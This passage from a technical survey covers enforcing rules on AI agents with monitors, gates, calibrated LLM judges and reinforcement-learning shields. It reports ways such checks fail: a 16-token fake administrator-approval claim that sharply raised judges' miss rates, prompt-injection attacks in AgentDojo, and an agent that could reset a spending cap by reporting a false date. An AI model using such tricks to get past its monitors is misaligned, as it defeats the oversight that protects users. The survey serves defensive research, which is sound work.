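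Schneider wrote policies as *security automata*, which are diagrams of states and permitted steps. The ban on sending after reading needs two states. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no permitted step for sending, so an attempt to send ends the program. The monitor only has to store the current state.

Not every safety property is enforceable, however. A 60-second limit on waiting is a safety property, but a monitor of this kind cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

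The same distinction explains why a gate can enforce FORGE's security scan rule but not AgenticRei's reporting deadline. The scan rule counts edited lines, which the gate controls, while the deadline counts days. Fifteen days without a report is a bad prefix, but its last event is the passing of a day, which the gate can't block.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, asked what a monitor could do if it could do more than terminate a program. Their *edit automaton* can also suppress the program's actions and insert new ones. It can therefore hold an action in a buffer while the program continues as if the action had happened, then release it once the sequence complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions similarly.

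With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce *renewal properties* if it can compute whether a finite trace complies and doing nothing is allowed. In a renewal property, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. To enforce the rule about confirmations, the automaton holds each payment until the program issues a confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the automaton never releases the payment, and the resulting trace still complies.

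This works if one confirmation settles all earlier payments. It fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and payments can overlap. Ligatti and colleagues give an equivalent example in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens:

open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, …

The program eventually closes every resource, so the infinite trace complies. But after the first step, at least one resource is always open, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it is holding.

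Buffering also requires that the monitor can convincingly simulate an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. The same applies to a payment confirmed by the payee's receipt, because the payee will not issue a receipt before being paid.

### Gates on irreversible actions

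Most tool calls that matter to an agent's users are like the email. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates that cannot take an allowed action back. For the first result, Ray assumes that every predicate the gate consults is always right. A *good prefix* is a finite sequence that contains no bad prefix. The theorem then covers any policy that at least one trace satisfies:

A sound and transparent gate exists if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes.

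What a gate "can recognise" depends on its memory and the tests it can run. For instance, a gate with no counters cannot recognise when spending exceeds a cap.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate keeps track of the actions that have taken effect. It allows a proposed action if adding it would still leave a good prefix, and blocks it otherwise. Only good prefixes take effect, so the gate is sound. Every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never interferes with a compliant trace and is therefore transparent.

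For the other direction, suppose a policy that is not a safety property had a sound and transparent gate. Some violating trace x would then have no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes would also begin some compliant trace. If a proposer attempts the actions of x one by one, the gate receives the same input at each step as it would on one of those compliant traces. Transparency requires it to allow the action there, so it must also allow it on x. All of x therefore takes effect, which contradicts the gate's soundness. The gate must also be able to recognise good prefixes, because a prefix is good exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

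The proof reaches a contradiction only if soundness means that the resulting trace complies with the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues. Ray's formal definition requires only that the trace have no bad prefix. The trace x has none, so under that definition a gate that allowed every payment would count as sound for the confirmation rule.

Ray also shows that a gate can't enforce any additional policies by making random decisions or replacing actions. Replacement can still make a block less disruptive. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that searches for an edited version of the agent's call that keeps the user's intent and provably satisfies the policy.

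### A daily cap and a promised confirmation

Suppose an agent may transfer at most 1,000 a day to any one recipient. The gate keeps a running total s for each recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer of v, the gate blocks it if s + v is more than 1,000. Otherwise, the gate allows the transfer and adds v to s.

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Verdict | Total after |
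|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 600 to Ada | 0 | allow | 600 |
| Monday, 500 to Ada | 600 | block | 600 |
| Monday, 400 to Ada | 600 | allow | 1,000 |
| Monday, 500 to Ben | 0 | allow | 500 |
| Tuesday, 500 to Ada | 0 | allow | 500 |

The daily transfer cap is a safety property because a transfer that exceeds it completes a bad prefix, and no later action reduces the day's total. The gate is sound and transparent as long as it takes the date from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date, it could reset the total at any time by reporting a new day.

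A rule might require every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. When the agent proposes its first payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because the agent may go on to confirm it and the gate can't interfere with a trace that obeys the rule. If the agent never confirms, the payment has already gone out and the rule is broken, and the gate could not have blocked the violation at any point.

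Policy writers can sometimes replace such a rule with a safety property that serves a similar purpose. For example, a gate can enforce "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. This replacement also blocks some behaviour the original rule permits, such as making two payments and then confirming both.

### Temporal rules on finite runs

Agents' tasks usually end, and once a run is over, it is clear whether a promised step took place. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to check agents against rules about the order of events. Its rule language has six basic forms. The right-hand column follows from their definitions.

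| Form | Requirement | Earliest point at which a violation is certain |
|---|---|---|
| absence | A never happens | the agent proposes A |
| precedence | A happens only after B | the agent proposes A without an earlier B |
| until | after A, no C until B has happened | the agent proposes C too early |
| response | after each A, B happens later | the run ends |
| bounded response | after each A, B happens within the next *n* events | *n* events pass without B |
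| resolution | the last A is resolved by the end | the run ends |

VIGIL blocks a pending call that would break a prohibition or a precondition. It checks open obligations when the run ends, so it detects violations of them rather than preventing them.

A rule can also require that two steps concern the same thing. In one example, an agent processes video from a car to find moving objects. It estimates the camera's own motion, uses the estimate to compute a mask of the moving objects, and then validates the mask. The mask passed, so each call looked correct, but the agent never validated the motion estimate. VIGIL's rule allows a step to use a value x only if an earlier step validated that same x. A solver finds that the recorded events contradict this rule and identifies the call that used the unchecked estimate.

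Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It flagged 69 of these, along with 8 of the 80 compliant runs. AgentSpec, which evaluates a rule only when a trigger action occurs, found 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each run as a whole, found 48 and raised 5 false alarms. The systems were much closer on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL found 298 of 300 violations, the judge 297 and AgentSpec 290, with similar numbers of false alarms. Remembering the run thus seems to help only with rules that depend on what happened earlier in it.

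VIGIL's errors came from its inputs. In one miss, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the trace did not contain them. In one false alarm, the language model that translated the written rules had dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar, so the rule blocked an ordinary change to one event.

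Recording events correctly also matters for rules with time limits. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, check such rules for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. One rule requires a clearance within a set period before a launch. A single tool call may make several facts true at once, such as a channel being open and a record having a new location. If the recorder gives each fact its own point in time, the rule's window no longer covers the intended calls, and nothing signals the error.

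### Policies that are hard to analyse

A gate can enforce a policy that its authors cannot fully analyse. A basic check on a new policy is whether it can ever block anything, since a mistake may leave a rule with no effect. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy that can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple theoretical computer with two such counters and a list of instructions. No program can decide for every Minsky machine whether it will eventually halt. Ray turns each machine into a policy. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the policy's state advances by one instruction, and the policy forbids the tick that would make the machine halt. The policy can therefore block something if and only if the machine halts. Enforcing the policy is still easy because the gate executes only one instruction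 per action.

The question becomes decidable under some restrictions. Counters may only go up, and the policy may compare each with fixed numbers but never with another counter. Rules about a recipient may use only that recipient's counters. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

- Once a total is above the highest number in any rule, its exact value no longer matters. With a cap of 1,000, the analysis can treat 1,001 and 50,000 alike.
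- Recipients don't affect each other, so if the agent can exceed the cap for anyone, it can do so in a run with only one recipient. The analysis has to consider just that one.

Ray shows that this problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the policy, though the running time may be very long. The restricted language covers the daily cap, a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, and a requirement to log in before reading data. The daily cap doesn't need a counter that resets, because each new day gets its own counter.

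Ray's method does not guarantee an answer for some ordinary business rules. A cap on spending after refunds needs a total that can go down, and "refunds never exceed payments" compares two totals. Some policies with such rules may still be analysable, because the impossibility proof relies on two unrestricted counters.

### Predicates that can be wrong

So far, every predicate has been reliable. A gate can compare a total with a cap exactly, but it has no exact test for whether an email contains personal data. For such a condition, it may ask a language model for a risk score between 0 and 1 and block the email if the score reaches a threshold θ. Two error rates then describe the judge:

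- miss rate β = the share of violations that score below θ
- false-block rate α = the share of compliant actions that score θ or more

Raising the threshold produces fewer false blocks but more misses. The available information limits how low both rates can be. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule blocks when a violation is sufficiently more likely than a compliant action to produce that information. No prompt or combination of judges using the same information can do better. More information can improve the best possible rule, but it may not improve a particular judge with a fixed prompt.

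Ray tested how much judges gain from knowing where an instruction came from. He built 123 pairs of calls with identical text, in which the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that ignored the source would score 50%, the same as chance. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7% at rating the unauthorized version as riskier, with ties counting as half. The 3-billion version scored 56.1%, and the half-billion version scored exactly 50%.

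A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. The harm classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in Ray's own set of 60 tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of the compliant ones. In AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of the attackers' goals, with a false-block rate of 10%.

### What calibration guarantees

The person who sets the threshold usually wants to limit misses. *Conformal calibration* does this with a sample of known violations and very few assumptions. For a target miss rate δ, the method is:

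1. Let the judge score n actions that are known to violate the policy.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, or block everything if k is 0.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score is among the lowest k, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1), and this is no more than δ.

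The method does not guarantee a low rate of false blocks. Ray had 23 judges score 132 texts from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of the users' tasks. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration examples, but Ray calibrated on half of the violations at a time, which gave only 17 or 18, so every judge blocked everything. Ray also gave the judges only short instructions without context, which made the task unusually hard. On Ray's set of 60 tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the 10% target while blocking only 3% of compliant calls.

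The guarantee about misses also holds only on average. The mean miss rate across many calibration samples stays within the target, but one unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes for a similar method in language-model reasoning. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee that the chosen judge's true miss rate is within the limit with, for instance, 95% probability. Because many hosted models give a verdict but no score, the method varies the judge's prompt instead of a threshold. It computes an upper confidence bound on each prompt's miss rate, keeps the prompts whose bound is within the limit, and chooses the one that lets the most harmless requests through. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none.

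The stronger guarantee takes more data. By their formula, a single prompt must catch 59 known violations without a miss to certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. With ten prompts, each must catch 104, because testing more prompts raises the chance that a poor one passes by luck.

Both guarantees assume that future violations resemble the sample. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to tool calls, reports that violations under a fixed threshold increased as the data became less like the calibration data. The guarantee also didn't extend to tools absent from the sample.

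An attacker can cause such a change deliberately. Ray added a 16-token claim of an administrator's approval to the text that the judges saw. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose clearly, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed somewhat fewer violations with the claim, but these changes were within the margin of error. The claim was one fixed sentence, so a determined attacker might do better. It can't affect the daily cap, because the cap's predicate doesn't use the text.

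### Errors over many actions

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long task. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

With β = 2% and H = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 50 attempts, it is about 64%, which matters if an attacker can retry. If only one action in ten is a violation, the risk over ten actions falls to about 2%.

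Misses are often not independent. If the agent repeats a violation in the same words and the judge always gives those words the same score, ten attempts carry the same 2% risk as one. In the worst case, no task has more than one miss, and the risk is 10 × 2% = 20%. Since this upper limit holds whether or not the misses are independent, Ray uses it to extend calibration to whole tasks. To keep the risk over ten actions at or below 5%, the gate needs a miss rate of 0.5% per violation, and calibrating for that takes at least 199 known violations instead of 19. Alternatively, Ray proposes calibrating on complete tasks, using the lowest-scoring violation in each. This removes the factor of ten but requires a sample of whole tasks that resemble future ones.

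False blocks accumulate in the same way. If errors are independent, a gate that wrongly blocks 5% of compliant calls will block at least one such call in about 64% of tasks that involve 20 of them.

### When a block changes what the agent does next

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent that is refused may give up, correct its mistake or try something worse. Error rates measured on recordings made without a gate can't show which of these it will do.

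Ray demonstrates this with two imaginary systems that each act at most twice. In both, the first action is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second action is always harmless, so recordings made without a gate look identical for both systems, and no analysis of them could tell an operator which system they had. If the gate blocks the first action, system A's second action is harmless, but system B's is a violation with probability p. The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first action in both systems. It can then stop blocking in A but must also block the second action in B. The expected number of false blocks is 1 − q in A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in B, or 0.8 and 1.3 when q = 0.2 and p = 0.5.

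A gate can do better if it remembers its earlier decisions. Ray worked out another two-step model in which a second attempt is much more likely to be a violation if the first looked risky, though the second attempt's score looks the same either way. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, the best gate with full memory averaged 0.551 false blocks per run. The best gate that used only the current score and step averaged 0.863, and the best fixed threshold averaged 1.137.

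Real agents do not always recover when a gate blocks an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports tests of a guardrail called AttriGuard. The guardrail blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked 9 authorized calls, and the agent failed to achieve the authorized result each time. In the simulated evacuations of Kekatos and colleagues, about four in five runs with a refusal still reached a compliant outcome.

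Ray also ran an agent with the gate in place, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and, for each condition, 949 AgentDojo episodes with prompt injections.

| Judge in the gate | Threshold | Calls blocked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | 45 (4.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office-work episodes, it blocked 85% of calls, although no attack had succeeded there even without a gate. The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter judge could be due to chance. These are small, older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges.

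A judge that does well on fixed texts can do poorly in the banking episodes. Gemma 2 9B, the reference judge in Ray's tests on the 132 texts, separated attacks from legitimate tasks fairly well there. In the banking episodes, it blocked 35% of calls at its strictest setting, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Ray then repeated 389 episodes with and without each gate and compared them in pairs. With the 3-billion judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent into them. That is plausible, but some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs. In the same 389 episodes without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded the first time and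 38 the second. Separating the two effects would take several runs of each episode under each condition.

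## Rules about consequences

The gates described so far work because the system can safely do nothing. If a transfer would exceed the daily cap, the gate blocks it and the day's total stays the same. A drone in the air can't safely do nothing, because it uses charge even while it hovers. If a gate steps in only when the battery is nearly empty, the drone can crash even if the gate blocks every remaining move.

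The daily cap is an *act rule*. It concerns the action itself, and the gate can check it from the proposed action, its arguments and the facts on record. "The drone must never run out of charge away from its base" is an *outcome rule* because it concerns what follows from an action. To apply it, the gate needs a *world model*, a description of how each action changes the world and what else may happen in the meantime. The airline's basic-economy rule is also an act rule. "Never rebook customers onto a connection they will probably miss" would be an outcome rule, requiring a model of delays.

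Tether doesn't need such a model because it can inspect a command's effects and then discard them, but nobody can undo a drone's flight this way.

### Conditions that a planner must preserve

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is an early account of outcome rules for software agents. In one example, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of the highway. In another, a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Both agents achieve their goal but cause harm through side effects.

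Their agent is a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They added two kinds of condition that the plan has to respect. For a condition C, such as "this file is compressed":

- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true after every step.
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true after the last step, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

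Both conditions are relative to the initial state. If C says that certain files must be private, the agent must not make any of them public, but it need not fix one that was already public. Dont-disturb conditions can never contradict each other, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

Suppose the agent has to free disk space, and a dont-disturb condition says that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting `paper.tex`. It compares each effect of the deletion with each condition and finds that the deletion would violate this one unless the file is on tape. It then has four possible responses:

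| Response | When it works | For `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| disavow | the effect was already true at the start | no, because the file exists |
| confront | the effect has a precondition that the planner can make false | no, because deletion always removes the file |
| evade | another step can keep the condition true | yes, by copying the file to tape first |
| refuse | always | drop the deletion and look for space elsewhere |

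A dont-disturb condition can prevent the agent from fulfilling a request at all. For example, if the agent can free space only by deleting files that it cannot back up, it must refuse the order. Each comparison takes little computation, but the effect on the search is hard to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up planning, but it may also send the planner into a search that never ends.

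A restore condition ranks below the user's goal, so it never causes a refusal. The planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal, ignoring tidiness, and then adds steps to clean up. If it cannot clean something up, it gives up on that condition and moves on to the next, so it may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied, and they say this is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

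The world model here is the list of effects for each action. The planner relies entirely on this list, so if a command's description omits an effect, the comparison misses any conflict that effect would cause. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent fully knows the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They consider the assumptions of a static world and complete information the most important to relax.

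### Shields as games against the environment

A shield relaxes the assumption that nothing else changes the world. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea for hardware too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for optimizing traffic, but three rules matter for safety. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

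The shield sits between the controller and the lamps and corrects forbidden outputs. It can't stop the controller, as Schneider's monitors do, or hold an output back, as an edit automaton does, because the lamps must show something at every moment. If the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield must immediately either leave the farm road green or turn both lights red. To make the shield return control quickly, Bloem and colleagues also limited how many steps in a row it may deviate from the controller's output after a single error.

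*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent has to try actions, including dangerous ones, to find out what they do. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

The shield has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, while it still satisfies every rule about its present position. Alshiekh and colleagues compute how early the shield must act by treating the situation as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. They let the environment do anything that the world model permits.

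Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to solve this game. It starts from the unsafe states and works backwards:

1. Put all unsafe states into a set D.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, some response by the environment leads into D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, if next(s, a, e) is the state that follows when the agent does a in state s and the environment responds with e, each round computes

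D′ = D ∪ {s : for every a there is an e such that next(s, a, e) ∈ D}

The states left outside D at the end form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible response keeps the system in that region. The computation runs before the agent starts work and takes time proportional to the size of the model.

### A drone with a limited battery

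Suppose a drone is d steps from its base and has b units of charge. In each time step it flies one step out, flies one step back or hovers, and each of these uses one unit. It can recharge at the base. The rule is that it must not run out of charge away from the base.

The unsafe states are those with no charge and a distance of at least 1. Working backwards adds one row in each round:

| Round | States added to D | Reason |
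|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 1, d at least 2 | every move leaves the drone away from base with no charge |
| 2 | b = 2, d at least 3 | every move leads to a state from round 1 |
| 3 | b = 3, d at least 4 | every move leads to a state from round 2 |
| 4 | b = 4, d at least 5 | every move leads to a state from round 3 |

The pattern continues up to a full battery, so the winning region is b ≥ d, which means the drone must always have enough charge to fly home.

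Suppose the drone is at d = 4 with b = 5 and proposes to fly one step further, to d = 5 with b = 4. A gate with the rule "charge above zero" allows this. If the drone then turns back at once, it reaches d = 2 with b = 1. Any next move would use the last unit, so the gate blocks them all, and the drone comes down anyway. The shield blocks the original move because it would leave b less than d. It would still allow the drone to fly home, or to hover once and then fly home.

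The shield makes no forecast during the flight, because the calculation has already turned the outcome rule into an act rule, "fly outward only if b ≥ d + 2", which any gate could evaluate. The 2 accounts for the consequences of flying outward, which are the step out and the extra step back.

Suppose an unpredictable gust of wind can double the units any step uses. The flight home can then take up to 2d units, so the winning region becomes b ≥ 2d. The state d = 4, b = 5 is now itself dangerous, and a shield active from the start would never have let the drone reach it. To fly outward from d = 4, the drone now needs 12 units instead of 6.

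Allowing for wind shortens the drone's range even on calm days. With a full charge of 12, the drone can fly 6 steps out in the still-air model, but in the windy model the shield turns it back after 3. If there is no wind, it returns with half its charge unused.

Alshiekh and colleagues show the same reasoning with a water tank and a rule about timing. The tank must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds whenever it opens or closes. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres while nothing flows out. The 93-litre limit comes from combining the specification with the model in a game of 602 states, and is not written in the specification itself.

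Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. In the previous section's terms, the shield is sound and as close to transparent as it can be given the information it has. Both results depend on the model. If the tank fills faster than the model allows, the game enters a state that counts as permanently won, and the shield stops blocking anything. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for a system that is outside the winning region, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the least risky action.

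A shield can also help with goals that no gate can enforce directly. It can't make a drone deliver its parcel, but it can stop the drone from using so much charge that delivery becomes impossible. Könighofer and colleagues note that this ensures delivery only under further assumptions about the agent, such as that it keeps exploring until it finds the destination.

### Shields that accept some risk

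A shield that treats the wind as an opponent ignores how likely a gust is. It blocks an action if any sequence of bad luck could then lead to a crash, however improbable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that instead use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.

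In Könighofer and colleagues' version, the shield allows an action if the agent could afterwards keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a limit ε. The horizon h is necessary because even a tiny risk at each step becomes a near certainty if the system runs long enough.

Suppose that each step of the drone's flight has an independent 10% chance of a gust that doubles its cost. The drone is at d = 3 with b = 6 and wants to fly one step further. That step and the four steps home cost 5 units plus one for each gust, so the drone can afford one gust. The chance of two or more is

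1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8.1%

A shield with a 10% limit allows the move, and one with a 5% limit blocks it. The worst-case shield also blocks it, because it requires 10 units of charge for this step.

In a simulated delivery task by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell of a grid with buildings. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of collision. With a shield that limited risk to 3% or 5%, it kept a little further from the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way round them and ended with a lower reward. Allowing some risk therefore led to better task performance than allowing none, but violations during training increased with the limit.

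The weakness of this kind of shield is that it checks each action without counting the risks the agent has already taken. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still take the risk once and behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

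*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully repair this. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which a shield cannot both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with any compliant agent. We can picture the proof's example as two rooms, each offering a safe action and a fatal one. The agent enters either room with equal probability, and the limit is 50%.

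An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the two rooms complies, because its total risk is exactly 50%. An agent that would choose it in both rooms has a risk of 100%. When an agent tries to take the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the second. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, it fails to stop an agent that would choose it in both. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that complies. A rule requiring absolute safety avoids this problem because it forbids the fatal action in both rooms.

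Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that keep one guarantee and weaken the other. An *optimistic* shield treats the paths not taken as if the agent had acted as safely as possible there, and a *pessimistic* shield as if it had acted as dangerously as possible. In one example, an agent passes through three stages with a total risk limit of 20%. The first two stages each offer a safe option and a shortcut with a 10% risk, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The agent proposes to toss a coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut.

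- The lowest possible total risk is 10%, which leaves 10 percentage points to spend. The coin toss uses 4.5 of them, so the optimistic shield allows it.
- The highest possible total risk is 27.1%, so the agent has to give up 7.1 points of risk before it may do as it likes. The coin toss gives up only 4.05, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

In the experiments, neither the pessimistic nor the optimistic shield was very useful. The pessimistic one permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third shield, which did better, starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the agent tries to do. After each run, it permits as many of those choices as it can without exceeding the limit. It doesn't update during a run, because that can let an unsafe agent through. The shield stays safe throughout and grows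 more permissive, but it may need very large records.

All these shields take the probabilities as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each probability from sampled experience, then computes the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The shield is safe with high confidence and restricts the agent less as samples accumulate. The paper also proves that its shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every value in the ranges. This looks incompatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, so the two papers probably define a shield differently. Heck's shields use only the path the agent has actually taken.

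Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a complete model. Their system learns to estimate the probability that a whole course of action, such as driving to the next junction, will finish safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agent did its task equally well. But a learned estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training, so the method loses some of the safety assurance that made shields attractive.

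*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that makes the models easier to produce. It writes the model automatically from the code of a simulated grid world and computes the risk of every action in every state. In one test, agents had to avoid slipping into lava. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few accidents. The model was accurate because the simulated world was itself a program, and no such code exists for the weather around a real drone.

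### Robots with explicit rules

Robotics researchers have put rules of both kinds into machines. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed a gate for armed robots, called a governor. It sits between the attack planner and the weapon and checks each proposed use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form and other data fields. When the governor intervenes, it warns the human operator of a possible infraction and notifies the planner, which can then look for another plan.

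A ban on firing at hospitals is close to an act rule, because the governor needs only the target's location and a reliable map to apply it. The requirement that force be proportionate is an outcome rule, because the governor must predict how much harm a weapon will do to people near the target. That prediction may be wrong even if the rule is perfect. It is unclear whether any army has used the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to adopt it.

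Researchers can get a guarantee without modelling the world by verifying only the robot's choices. They write the decision-making part as a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is an entry in the program's fact store. A model checker then runs the program on every combination of inputs it could receive. Researchers have used this method to check a controller for unmanned aircraft against three of the rules of the air, one of which requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. They proved that whenever the program's fact store records another aircraft approaching head-on, it also records that the program's own aircraft is heading to the right.

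The proof does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, since a faulty sensor could leave the program unaware of the other aircraft. Nobody can prove that a satellite will always stay on its path either, because a broken fuel line may push it off. But researchers could prove that the satellite's program would form the intention to return once it noticed the deviation. One failed attempt at a proof exposed a bug that made the satellite try to move to two places at once. The method can verify the program's choices exhaustively, but the accuracy of its beliefs needs separate evidence.

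A group led from the US Naval Postgraduate School relies on the same division in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais et al., 2022). The group writes missions for unmanned vehicles in a machine-readable language that military commanders can also follow. A mission is a graph of goals, and each goal ends when the vehicle succeeds, fails permanently, or detects that continuing would breach a constraint. Because the third outcome is separate from failure, the commander can plan for it, for instance by requiring the vehicle to consult a human before it uses lethal force.

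Brutzman and colleagues translate each mission into a formal ontology, a set of logical definitions that a program can reason with. They can then prove that the vehicles can achieve the goals and that no way of carrying out the mission breaks a constraint. The ontology records which constraints each vehicle can identify, and the proof assumes these entries are true. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. For an underwater vehicle with poor sonar, the proof's reliability depends mostly on that assumption.

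Their choice of logic, the ontology language OWL, also caused trouble. The gates described earlier usually treat a missing fact as false, but OWL treats it as unknown, so a restriction meant to rule something out can instead lead the reasoner to infer that some unmentioned object exists. The researchers are therefore looking at another language.

Better predictions do not by themselves make a robot behave better. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) with a robot that predicted how its possible actions would affect a human and chose the one that served the human best. A small change to the rule for choosing among the predicted outcomes made the robot compete with the human, and another made it aggressive. The world model, which predicted the consequences, was as useful for harming the person as for helping. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism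 be tamper-proof therefore matters even more for outcome rules, because anyone who can edit the rule can also use the world model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extends this approach to AI systems in general. In its proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The drone's shield is a simple example. Its world model is how much charge each step uses, its specification is the ban on running out of charge away from base, and the backward calculation serves as the verifier.

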